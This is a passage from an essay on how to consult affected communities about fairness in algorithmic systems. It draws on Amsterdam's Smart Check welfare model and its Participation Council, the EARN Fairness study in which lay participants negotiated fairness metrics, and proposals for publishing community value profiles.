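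An expert from Ghana said that technology companies prefer to work with communities that have smartphones, electricity and fast internet. An impact ratio compares only people who applied, so it can be a perfect 1.0 even when a whole region has no means of applying. Someone who understands fairness as access would want to know what share of people in each region could use the system at all, which is just as measurable.

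The study can't show what the public in any country thinks, because all 14 interviewees were specialists and seven of the ten countries had only one interviewee. People within one country also disagree, as the American arguments over hiring have shown, so replacing one global definition with one per country would leave the same problem within each country.

### When the people consulted disagree

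Critics often ask whether the people consulted are representative, and the answer depends on whom they are meant to represent. A random sample of Amsterdam's residents would include few welfare recipients. The Participation Council more closely represented the people Smart Check would score, although some of its members were advocates rather than recipients. The city government abolished the council in January 2024 after an evaluation found that the arrangement wasn't working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Under the rules for its successor, clients or representatives of their organisations must fill at least six of up to twelve seats (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam*, 2025).

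Even a well-chosen panel will disagree, and somebody then has to combine its members' views. *EARN Fairness* (2024) tested this with 18 people who had no background in AI. Each ranked metrics for a credit-scoring model alone, then negotiated in a team of six. No metric had majority support at the start. After the first team dropped its least popular options by majority vote, three members wanted counterfactual fairness and three wanted approval rates to be equal between groups of people with similar jobs or savings. One member objected that group metrics would favour one of two people with identical incomes because of the group she belonged to. Another replied that looking only at individuals neglects fairness across society. The teams eventually agreed, but the chosen metric alone wouldn't show how evenly the first team had divided.

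Averaging hides even more of the disagreement among participants. The 18 participants also said how large a gap between groups they would accept. Their answers ranged from 0 to 30 percentage points, with an average of 9.3. A model with a gap of 9 points would meet the average limit but exceed the limits of half of the participants. The report could instead state that nine of the 18 people would accept this gap and nine would not. That sentence is almost as short as the average, and it shows readers that the question is still open.

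Developers can keep disagreement in the model as well as in the report. In one of Mushkani's cases, a model that rates how inclusive streets are produces 28 separate outputs, by group and criterion, so it can rate a street as inclusive for one group but not another. However, its scores are only as representative as the 12 people who provided its training labels by rating 60 locations, and the developers applied it to about 45,000 images.

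Mayer (2025), in *Infrastructuring Contestability*, goes further and proposes that communities publish their own value profiles, from which each user picks the ones that should guide an AI system. Nobody has tested the idea, and Mayer accepts that it could isolate communities from one another and favour the well-funded ones. It might suit a news feed, where two people can have different rules, but it doesn't suit welfare, because an applicant can't choose the rules by which the city investigates her. Mayer's proposal for public bodies is more modest. A police force, for example, would publish how much weight it gives to violent crime and to minor offences.

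Someone still has to make the decision after disagreements are published. Amsterdam had to choose whether to run Smart Check, and an elected politician was probably the right person to make that choice, with experts explaining the trade-offs and courts protecting basic rights. But he owed the welfare recipients' council, which had advised the city to stop, a public answer to its objections. The Algorithm Register would have been an obvious place for one. Its entry for Smart Check now marks the model as out of use, but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than the old method did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry links to an impact assessment but omits the council's advice.
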